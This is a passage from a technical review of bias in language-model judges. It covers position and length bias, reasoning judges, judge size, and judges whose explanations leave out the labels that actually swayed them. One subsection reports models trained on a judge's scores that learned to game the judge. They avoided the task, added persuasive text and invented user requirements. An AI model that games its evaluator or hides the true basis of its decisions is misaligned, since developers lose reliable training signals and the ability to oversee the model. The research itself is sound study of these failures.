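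Some of the apparent certainty comes from looking at a single explanation. The judge's overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the explanations that it might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(explanation) × P(A | explanation)

If 60% of a judge's possible explanations lead it to prefer A with probability 0.98 and the other 40% lead it to prefer A with probability 0.02, its overall probability of preferring A is about 0.60. A developer who samples one explanation gets a label of either 0.98 or 0.02. Averaging over several explanations would recover a graded label but take more compute. *Constitutional AI* clamped its labels partly because it sampled only one chain of thought for each. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test repeated sampling, and they tried only one explanation prompt for each format.

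GPT-4o showed less position bias when ranking six MT-Bench answers in one prompt if it first wrote a verdict on every pair. The correlation between an answer's place in the prompt and its rank fell from 0.056 to 0.041, but accuracy also fell, from 86.8% to 83.7%.

### Explanations that omit what changed the verdict

An explanation that doesn't reduce bias could still be useful if it revealed the bias to a developer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (*The Silent Judge*, 2025) tested whether judges mention irrelevant information that affects their verdicts. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They added a sentence about each text to the prompt, saying for example that a human expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5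 Flash, chose the better text and gave a short reason.

The researchers then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged. With the first answer labelled as new (2025) and the second as old (1950), GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs. With the labels reversed, it chose it in 42%, a shift of 30 percentage points. The next table gives the shift towards the first label in each row.

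| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown source | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These shifts are differences between two selection rates, not flip rates, so a shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. More may have changed in ways that cancelled out. Shifts of 3 to 7 points could each be chance in samples this small, but all 17 go in the expected direction. Some of the labels are also somewhat relevant, since a judge that can't check a factual answer might reasonably favor one attributed to an expert, or mark down one from 1950 as possibly out of date.

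If a judge uses such a label, though, an honest explanation should mention it. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any explanation, on either dataset. Both attributed their choices to qualities of the text such as clarity, fluency or completeness. A developer reading these explanations could have discovered the labels' effect only by swapping the labels.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge explains before choosing, because the required output listed the chosen response before the reason. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which chains of thought also justified a biased answer without revealing the source of the bias, but those models were answering questions rather than judging responses. Repeating the label swaps with the two output fields reversed would run the same test on a judge that explains first.

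## Are reasoning models less biased judges?

The explanations in the previous section came from ordinary models, and many were only a few sentences long. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in a much longer trace before answering. In that trace, a model can redo a calculation, compare the answers several times and reverse an early conclusion. This could make it a less biased judge. It could also just make it better at telling which answer is right, which by itself would leave fewer verdicts for position and length to change.

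### One model with its reasoning on and off

The cleanest comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off. Jayarao and colleagues did this with Qwen3 4B, keeping the judging prompts the same. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench and changed one irrelevant thing at a time. They swapped the order of the answers, had another model pad the worse answer, labelled an answer as written by Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, or added a sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

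| Change | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 95.3 / 95.3 | 72.8 / 80.0 | 88.9 / 93.4 | 76.4 / 96.4 | 83.4 / 91.3 |
| Worse answer padded | – | 59.5 / 71.9 | – | 88.3 / 95.1 | 73.9 / 83.5 |
| Author named | 97.7 / 96.9 | 85.7 / 83.7 | 94.9 / 95.7 | 86.5 / 96.6 | 91.2 / 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 94.7 / 95.4 | 84.1 / 89.1 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 84.4 / 96.6 | 89.2 / 93.8 |

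Every average improved, but maths and code pairs account for nearly two thirds of the rise in position consistency, and ordinary chat pairs didn't improve. When the prompt named an author, reasoning made the verdicts slightly less stable on both kinds of chat pair. With 1,000 pairs spread over four categories, a drop of one or two points could be due to chance.

Some of the improvement is probably reduced noise. The irrelevant sentence about the animal shelter gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer, so the share of verdicts it changes is a rough measure of how easily verdicts change for any reason. With reasoning on, that share fell 4.6 points, from 10.8% to 6.2%, while the share changed by swapping the order of the answers fell 7.9 points. More than half of the gain in position consistency could therefore come from verdicts being steadier in general.

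The same check gives a mixed result for length. On hard chat pairs, padding changed 40.6% of verdicts without reasoning and 28.1% with it. Subtracting the changes caused by the irrelevant sentence leaves about 25 points without reasoning and 17 with it, so reasoning seems to have reduced the effect of length there. On maths and code with reasoning off, padding changed fewer verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, so there was no length effect for reasoning to reduce.

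Accuracy also rose, from 60.1% to 78.8% on hard chat and from 77.1% to 96.1% on maths and code. If the judge always picked a winner, these figures and its position consistency imply that the share of hard chat pairs it got wrong in both orders fell from about 26% to 11%, while the share where its verdict changed with the order fell only from 27% to 20%. Most of the accuracy gain on hard chat therefore came from a drop in errors that swapping the answers can't detect. Some of those errors may have come from a preference for style or length, and others from misjudging the content.

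In the illustrative model from the first section, a larger perceived quality gap d would produce both the higher accuracy and the fewer reversals even if the weight on position stayed the same, so this experiment doesn't show whether position bias itself fell. It also tested bias only in a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small for a judge. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got 46.6% of hard chat pairs right even with reasoning on, which is worse than guessing.

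### Two reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two pairs of much larger models. One pair is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. The other is Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs to make it reason similarly, a process called distillation.

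The researchers used four preference datasets and four factual ones. In the preference datasets, each question comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the judge has to pick the preferred one. The factual datasets contain exam questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options and one correct choice, so answering them is closer to taking an exam than to judging. The researchers measured accuracy and a robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after they add a cue or move the answers (one minus the flip rate).

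The next table shows accuracy on three of the preference datasets when the preferred answer came first and when it came last. A judge without position bias would have the same accuracy in both cases.

| Judge | Emerton-DPO, first / last | Orca-DPO, first / last | Truthy-DPO, first / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% / 65% | 76% / 73% | 70% / 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | 61% / 72% | 73% / 68% | 62% / 71% |
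| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 59% / 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% / 85% | 71% / 82% | 73% / 78% |

On Emerton-DPO, the gap was smaller for the reasoning model in both pairs. It was 54 points for DeepSeek V3 and 25 for R1, and 25 points for Llama 3.3 and 11 for the distilled version. Llama 3.3 favoured the first answer, while the distilled version favoured the last. R1 also had a smaller gap than V3 on the other datasets, including Py-DPO, a set of programming questions, where the gap was 32 points for V3 and 3 for R1. The Llama result doesn't hold on Orca-DPO and Truthy-DPO, where Llama 3.3 had almost no gap and the distilled version had a slightly larger one.

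These figures allow a rough separation of position bias from the ability to recognise the better answer. Suppose every pair in a dataset has the same perceived quality gap d. The judge is then right with probability sigmoid(d + p) when the better answer comes first and sigmoid(d − p) when it comes last. Writing F and L for those two accuracies, and logit(x) for ln(x/(1 − x)), gives

d = [logit(F) + logit(L)]/2 and p = [logit(F) − logit(L)]/2

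On Emerton-DPO, V3 and R1 recognised the preferred answer equally well (d is 1.07 for both), but position affected R1 less than half as much (p is −0.66 for R1 and −1.52 for V3). A negative p means that the judge favours the last answer. The pattern is similar across all four datasets. The average d is 1.19 for V3 and 1.16 for R1, and p is at least 50% closer to zero for R1 on each dataset. This is better evidence of a real fall in position bias than the Qwen3 result, although reasoning is not the only difference in how R1 and V3 were trained. In the Llama pair, the distilled model also showed less position bias on Emerton-DPO, but it was a worse judge, with d falling from 1.41 to 0.70.

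R1 favoured one position less than V3 did, but its verdicts were no more stable. When the researchers moved the answers, R1's robustness rate averaged 0.82 over the four preference datasets, compared with 0.85 for V3. Random changes also lower this rate, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 allows many of them. R1's verdicts apparently changed about as often as V3's, but the changes were less likely to favour the same position.

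On the exam questions, position barely affected R1. It got 92% of the chemistry questions right when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last, compared with 57% and 37% for V3. Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist position bias better on factual material. However, this result may reflect R1's ability in chemistry, since a model that can work out the answer has little need to rely on position. The distilled model's exam results are too erratic to help settle this, as its accuracy on unaltered psychology questions was 75% in one experiment and 9% in another.

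### Is the last answer mistaken for a conclusion?

Three of the four judges in the table, two of them reasoning models, favoured the last answer on Emerton-DPO. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from training examples in which long reasoning leads to a final answer. A model trained on such examples might treat the first answer as a step in the reasoning and the last one as its conclusion.

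V3's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. V3 is not a reasoning model, yet it favoured the last answer more strongly than R1 on all four preference datasets. The researchers attribute this to training data shared by DeepSeek's models. If they are right, R1's preference may come from that data, and reasoning may have weakened it. V3 also favoured early options in the ten-option exam questions, so it doesn't generally treat the last option as a conclusion.

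The distilled Llama gives the explanation more support, because it shifted towards choosing the last answer on Emerton-DPO and Truthy-DPO after training on reasoning traces. But those traces came from R1, so the model may have acquired R1's preference along with its style of reasoning. A Llama model trained to reason without any text from DeepSeek would be a better test.

The researchers tested their idea by inserting the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. This increased the DeepSeek judges' preference for the second answer, an effect called superficial reflection bias. The phrase makes the second answer look like a correction of the first, even though it isn't one. V3, which is not a reasoning model, reacted similarly, so the effect isn't limited to reasoning models. Testing a neutral interruption of the same length would show whether the effect depends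 on imitating reasoning or occurs with any text between the answers.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in more judges. They placed the better answer first and inserted the phrase. To test position, they moved the better answer from first to second. To test length, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the better answer less wordy and the worse one wordier. The table gives the percentage of originally correct verdicts that each change made wrong. Zhou and colleagues class the first three judges as reasoning models.

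| Judge | Position | Length | "Wait" phrase | All 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 26.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias. All three reasoning models look much less biased than a small model such as Qwen2.5 7B, but so does Kimi K2, a large model without a reasoning trace. Kimi K2 was far more sensitive to position than the reasoning models, but less sensitive to length than R1 and o4-mini. The "wait" phrase affected Kimi K2 about as much as it affected o4-mini, and less than it affected the other two reasoning models. Kimi K2's overall figure is almost the same as o4-mini's.

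The measure also counts only the correct verdicts that became wrong, not the wrong verdicts that became correct. When both are counted, the twelve cues together lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.2 for Kimi K2, 4.9 for R1 and 4.5 for o4-mini. By this count, two of the three reasoning models, R1 and o4-mini, were more biased than Kimi K2, the ordinary model.

The position measure detects only a preference for the first answer. A judge that favours the second tends to get a pair wrong when the better answer comes first, and the measure excludes such pairs. R1's low figure of 7.9% is therefore compatible with the preference for the last answer that Wang, Lou and colleagues found. The "wait" test has a related problem, because it always puts the better answer first. The small Qwen3 8B had the lowest figure in that test, at 7.1%, but its strong preference for the first answer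 (45.8% in the position test) may have kept the phrase from changing its choice.

### Judges from 2026

Most of the models above are now old, and position bias seems to have shrunk considerably since. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) gave the same pairwise prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. To remove most of the random variation that complicates the earlier studies, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they altered the prompt. After this subtraction, swapping the answers changed 21% and 37% of verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6% for any of the newer ones.

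Reasoning while judging can't be the main cause, because three of the five newer judges (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B) had it switched off. It can't be switched off in the other two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the researchers set it to low. These two were no less biased, averaging 11.3 and 9.7 changes per 100 across all the bias tests, compared with 8.6 to 9.7 for the other three. Norman and colleagues, who also switched reasoning off where they could, measured a position bias of only 0.004 for Kimi K2.5 and an average of 0.020 for three Claude models, on a scale where 0 means that both slots win equally often.

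Every generative judge in the study by Lukassen and colleagues wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The researchers also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer without writing anything. All eight showed position bias, with up to 24 changes per 100. Two of them build on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed almost no position bias as a generative judge. The missing explanation could be the reason, but these models also had extra training and received the question in another form, so the study can't separate the causes.

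Length bias has changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges penalised it and often rejected the better answer once it contained redundant sentences. It is debatable whether this is a bias. Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one surpasses the other only in clarity and coherence. Padding makes it less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be right.

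None of these comparisons varies the amount of reasoning in a current judge while keeping everything else the same. The closest is *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which switched reasoning on and off in five frontier models that judged moral scenarios. Reasoning made three models' verdicts depend less on the demographic details of the people in the scenarios, and made no model's verdicts depend more on them. But the average reasoning trace ranged from 33 tokens for Claude, about two sentences, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Switching reasoning on can therefore produce very different amounts of it, so a developer studying how reasoning affects preference labels should also measure the length of the traces.

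### When the judge reads the answerer's reasoning

The answer being judged may also come from a reasoning model, and a developer can show that model's reasoning to the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether this helps. Qwen3 8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. Each judge received one answer at a time, with or without the reasoning behind it, and directly labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

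The researchers report each kind of error as a share of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers gives the error rates below, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% / 86% | 16% / 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% / 74% | 6% / 6% |
| GLM-4 32B | 61% / 83% | 3% / 1% |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 19% / 57% | 25% / 15% |
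| GPT-4o | 30% / 29% | 11% / 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% / 23% | 9% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 9% / 44% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Reasoning that starts from a false premise can still be coherent from there on, and these judges apparently took coherence for correctness. GLM-4-Z1 is the reasoning version of GLM-4. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the ordinary version in both conditions, but the visible reasoning tripled its error rate. (The researchers asked all judges for a verdict without intermediate reasoning, so this reflects the model's training and not a trace of its own.)

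DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the reasoning, but they also rejected many more right ones. Claude's accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. With the same error rates on a set where half the answers were right, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. Reasoning can also persuade these stronger judges to accept more answers, as every judge did when it saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning for the answers that model wrote.

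Judges' verdicts also depend on how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues took a set of answers, 44.8% of which were correct, and inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one stating how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They left the final answers unchanged. With the sentences at the beginning, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's share fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. With the sentences at the end, GPT-4o accepted 39.2%.

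For preference labels, removing the reasoning from both answers before judging them is safest. Showing it for only one answer would be worse than showing it for both, as with old scores in the prompt. Removing it may not be enough, because judges can also overrate a reasoning model's finished text. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 58.0%. Three of the panel's five judge configurations used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the panel provides less independent evidence than five different models would.

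### Training on a reasoning judge's verdicts

Tests on fixed sets of answers can miss biases that matter in training, because a model in training keeps producing new answers and shifts toward those the judge scores highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning by training models on their scores. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Only the reasoning judges also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained three small models on the judges' scores and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the models' answers to new prompts.

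Models trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received scores near the maximum of 9 from that judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge without giving better answers. A larger judge only delayed it. When models were trained with a reasoning judge, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set didn't predict whether it would stay reliable when models trained on its scores. The table shows each judge's agreement, where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the models trained on its scores.

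| Judge | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without learning from gpt-oss-120b's traces | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, after learning from those traces | 89.3 | Rose |

The second and fourth judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often but had opposite effects in training. The third judge also reasoned before scoring, so reasoning alone wasn't enough. Judges that learned from shorter reasoning traces, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, produced weaker models on average, and reward hacking was worse with the shortest traces.

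However, Liu and colleagues found that the high scores came from misleading the judge rather than from answering well. In the more than 100 outputs they read from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with a reasoning judge, the model consistently avoided the task and added text to persuade the judge that this was the right response. The trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b when the judging prompt was rewritten to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the pairwise judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, the 8B model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

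The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces, so they may have acquired its weaknesses along with its standards. A model that exploits a shared weakness would score well with both the reasoning judge and gpt-oss-120b. The experiment didn't measure position or length bias, but it gives a reason to doubt that high scores from another AI judge show a reasoning judge is safe to train on. Liu and colleagues would have needed human ratings to show how good the trained models' answers were.

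The same pattern appeared with pairwise judges, although training took about six times as long because the judge had to compare the sampled answers with one another. The model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It did this partly by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and could then mark down the other answer for not meeting them. In the pointwise format, such text can still raise the score of the answer that contains it, but it can't lower the other answer's score, because the judge reads that answer in a separate prompt.

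## Are larger judges less biased?

A larger judge costs more per label, so developers often use a small one. The oldest comparison of sizes suggests that smaller judges have more position bias. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model (L) picked the same slot both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one (S) on 21% and the smallest (XS) on 56%. The favored slot also changed with size. When L picked the same slot twice, it was the first slot in 94% of cases, while S and XS picked the second in 91% and 99% of theirs. Random variation would split these cases evenly between the slots, so even L's 18% was mostly position bias.

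L agreed with human raters on 78.0% of pairs, S on 73.8% and XS on 62.7%. If we assume that a judge agrees with people half the time on pairs where it picks the same position in both orders, then the three judges agreed with people on 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs. Position bias would then account for about 10 of the 11 points between S and XS. This estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders, which may have made the labels on the position-biased pairs better than chance.

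### Twelve judges in seven languages

*PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark from November 2026, covers much newer models. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers, a little over half of them in English and the rest in six other languages. For each pair, one person chose A, B or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges then answered the same five questions in a single call, once in each order. (The benchmark also measures self-preference, which followed no simple order of size.)

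The table measures agreement with people as a macro-F1 score out of 100, which gives A, B and tie equal weight. A judge therefore can't score well by always giving the most common label. Readable verdicts are those the researchers could extract from the judge's output. The position score is +1 when the first slot wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. The last column shows how much more often the judge than people preferred the longer answer, in percentage points.

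| Judge | Agreement with people | Readable verdicts | Position score | Position consistency | Length preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 100.0% | +0.01 | 86.8% | +2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 99.9% | −0.07 | 83.2% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5 | 95.2% | −0.01 | 68.1% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.2 | 97.7% | +0.01 | 78.0% | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3 | 99.2% | 0.00 | 87.4% | +6.6 |
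| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.6 | 99.3% | +0.19 | 70.9% | +9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 97.9% | +0.24 | 55.2% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.6 | 87.6% | +0.13 | 63.8% | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.8 | 99.3% | +0.16 | 67.0% | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.8 | 73.2% | +0.48 | 31.1% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 74.3% | +0.30 | 43.7% | +1.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 62.7% | +0.23 | 41.9% | −2.0 |

Judges from different families differ in training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The table includes two pairs of judges that each share a release, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama 3.1. In both pairs, the larger judge favoured the first slot less and changed fewer verdicts when the answers were swapped, but the improvement was much bigger for Qwen2.5.

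Training can matter as much as size. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but its position consistency was 16 points higher. Qwen3 32B has less than half the parameters of Qwen2.5 72B and showed almost no lean. Nearly a third of its verdicts still changed with the order. Some of these changes were probably random, because the researchers ran each prompt only once, at a temperature of 0.6. The lean also depended on the task and the language. Averaged over the judges, it was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness, and it was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

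The pattern is less regular among commercial models. The next table shows the position bias that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench, where 0.05 means one slot won 55% of the time.

| Larger model | Smaller model from the same company |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: 0.004 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.002 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.125 |
| GPT-4o: 0.045 | GPT-4o-mini: 0.047 |
| GPT-4.1: 0.053 | GPT-4.1-mini: 0.050 |
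| GPT-5.4: 0.083 | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.013 |

The larger model had clearly less position bias in the Gemini pair but clearly more in the GPT-5.4 pair. GPT-5.4-mini also agreed with people less than any of the other 20 judges on this benchmark did, so low position bias doesn't guarantee good judgment. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, and the two models in a pair may have been trained quite differently.

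Position bias has been compared across more sizes of one model family on exam questions, although answering them isn't judging. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option through all four positions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. When Qwen3 models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points with 1.7 billion parameters, 6.6 with 8 billion, 7.8 with 32 billion and 12.1 with 235 billion. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gap fell steadily as model size increased, from 5.1 to 2.7 points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3 judges on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with smaller and less regular changes at larger sizes.

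### Why a better judge may still fail on close pairs

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models base their verdicts more faithfully on the content. In the illustrative model, this could mean a larger quality gap d with the same position weight p. Suppose two judges both have p = 1, but d is always three times as large for the stronger judge. On a pair where d is 1 for the weaker judge, the weaker judge gives the same verdict in both orders 50% of the time and the stronger one 87%. On a near-tie where d is 0.1 for the weaker judge, the figures are 39% and 40%.

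Norman and colleagues' results on a harder benchmark fit this account. On JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness, the median share of verdicts that changed with answer order was 17%, up from 9% on MT-Bench. The share rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, and both judges matched only about two thirds of the JudgeBench labels. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched about 96%, so most pairs were probably clear-cut for them, and they changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

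*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) adds less support than it seems to. Four judges matched the JudgeBench label on 60–69% of pairs where the order of the answers didn't change the verdict, and on 47–51% of pairs where it did. Every pair where the verdict changed includes one right verdict and one wrong one, so agreement on those pairs would be near 50% even if the judge could tell the answers apart quite well in one of the orders.

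Soumik (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, gave five judges two copies of the same answer and found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. This doesn't establish how judges behave on close pairs, because a judge can recognise two copies and declare a tie. On MT-Bench pairs, where the answers weren't identical, recording a tie whenever GPT-4o's verdicts differed between the two orders raised its share of ties from 4% to 21%, so the order still affected many verdicts.

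### Length bias relative to people

In *PRIMEAPE*, the larger judge favoured longer answers more in both pairs of judges from the same release. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers 11.3 and 9.9 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less than people did. Larger judges also weren't reliably less influenced by style in tests by Tripathi and colleagues.

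Comparing judges with people on the same pairs accounts for cases where the longer answer is better. On average, judges preferred the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. The researchers averaged each judge's rate over both answer orders. A tie evidently counts as half a win, since people's rate for safety is 51.0% even though they called 94.6% of the safety pairs ties.

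The excess grew with the difference in length. For overall quality, judges were 0.2 points below people when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points above them when one answer was at least twice as long. When people rated two answers as tied but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. These ties are the closest the benchmark comes to holding quality constant, but the longer answers still had different content, so judges may have valued some of the extra material more than people did.

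This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations between length and verdict that Norman and colleagues reported. The correlation was 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of 21 judges, and 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. If people also tend to prefer the longer answer on MT-Bench, even a judge that agreed with them perfectly should show a clearly positive correlation.

### Noise that looks like a lack of bias

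The small judges' low length-bias figures may only reflect poor judging. A judge that tossed a coin would pick the longer answer half the time, about 10 points less often than people, and so would appear to favour short answers. GPT-4o-mini picks the longer answer 71.5% of the time, 11.3 points more often than people. If coin tosses decided half of its verdicts, that share would fall to 60.8%, about half a point above people's.

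Position bias hides a preference for length in the same way. A judge that picks the same slot in both orders chooses the longer answer once and the shorter answer once, so its average is 50% however strongly it favors long answers. Qwen2.5 7B did this on 49.2% of its decisions and Qwen2.5 72B on 12.0%. If we take people's average of 60.2% as the baseline for both judges and exclude those decisions, the longer answer's share is about 66% for the 7B judge and 72% for the 72B judge. The gap between them falls from 10.8 points to about 5. For the two Llama 3.1 judges, it falls from 4.4 points to about 1.5.

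The researchers also recalculated the average excess over people without Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, whose output was often unreadable, and it rose from 4.7 to 6.5 points. These three judges had the lowest values, and dropping the lowest values always raises an average, so the rise itself proves little. But the three were singled out for unreadable output, and if that were unrelated to the length figures, the three judges with the most unreadable output would also have the three lowest length figures only once in 220 times.

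Among the other nine judges, those that agreed more with people had a weaker length preference, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This correlation is partly unavoidable, since a judge that picks long answers more often than people do must disagree with them on some pairs. The number of parameters explains little of the difference in length preference. Qwen3 32B had the smallest excess of the nine, at 2.2 points, compared with 8.9 for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen3 32B is newer and can reason before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other two judges with a small excess, can also reason before answering.

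A noisy judge is no safer as a source of preference labels. Random choices weaken the labels' link to quality as much as their link to length, so the relative strength of the two stays the same. Given enough labels, a reward model can still learn a preference for length that was too weak to detect in a test of the judge.

### Padded and truncated answers

Pairs with an obvious winner can show whether a judge's low length-bias score comes from random verdicts. Soumik's five judges compared 50 answers averaging 64 words with versions that a model had expanded to an average of 178 words without adding facts. The judges should call these pairs ties, and the score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. In 25 other pairs, a program had cut a 485-word answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that guessed would score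 about 0 on the first test and 50% on the second.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs | Complete answer chosen, truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always picked the complete answer, so their low scores on the expanded pairs can't be due to noise. Llama and the two Gemini models also favoured complete answers, but they favoured extra length even when it added little. The scores are approximate, partly because the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs, so the longer answer in those pairs wasn't the padded one.

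Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded people's preference for longer answers by 6.6 points in *PRIMEAPE*, but it slightly favoured the shorter answer here. It may favour extra content more than people do without favouring extra words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are harder to explain. It exceeded people's preference only slightly in *PRIMEAPE* but strongly preferred the expanded answers here.

Only the two Gemini models come from the same family, and the larger one had the stronger length preference. With 50 pairs, the difference of 0.16 could come from as few as four verdicts, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size. The test also included no judge as weak as Qwen2.5 7B. If that model picked the complete answer nearly every time and still showed no preference for padding, its low length figure in *PRIMEAPE* would be much more convincing.

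## Does training a model to judge remove its biases?

References and new prompts leave the judge model unchanged, but developers can also fine-tune it on examples that a biased judge would get wrong. Such examples are easiest to make for position bias, because swapping two answers gives a new example in which the same answer should still win. They are harder to make for length bias, because the correct label is less certain when a longer version of an answer may really be better.

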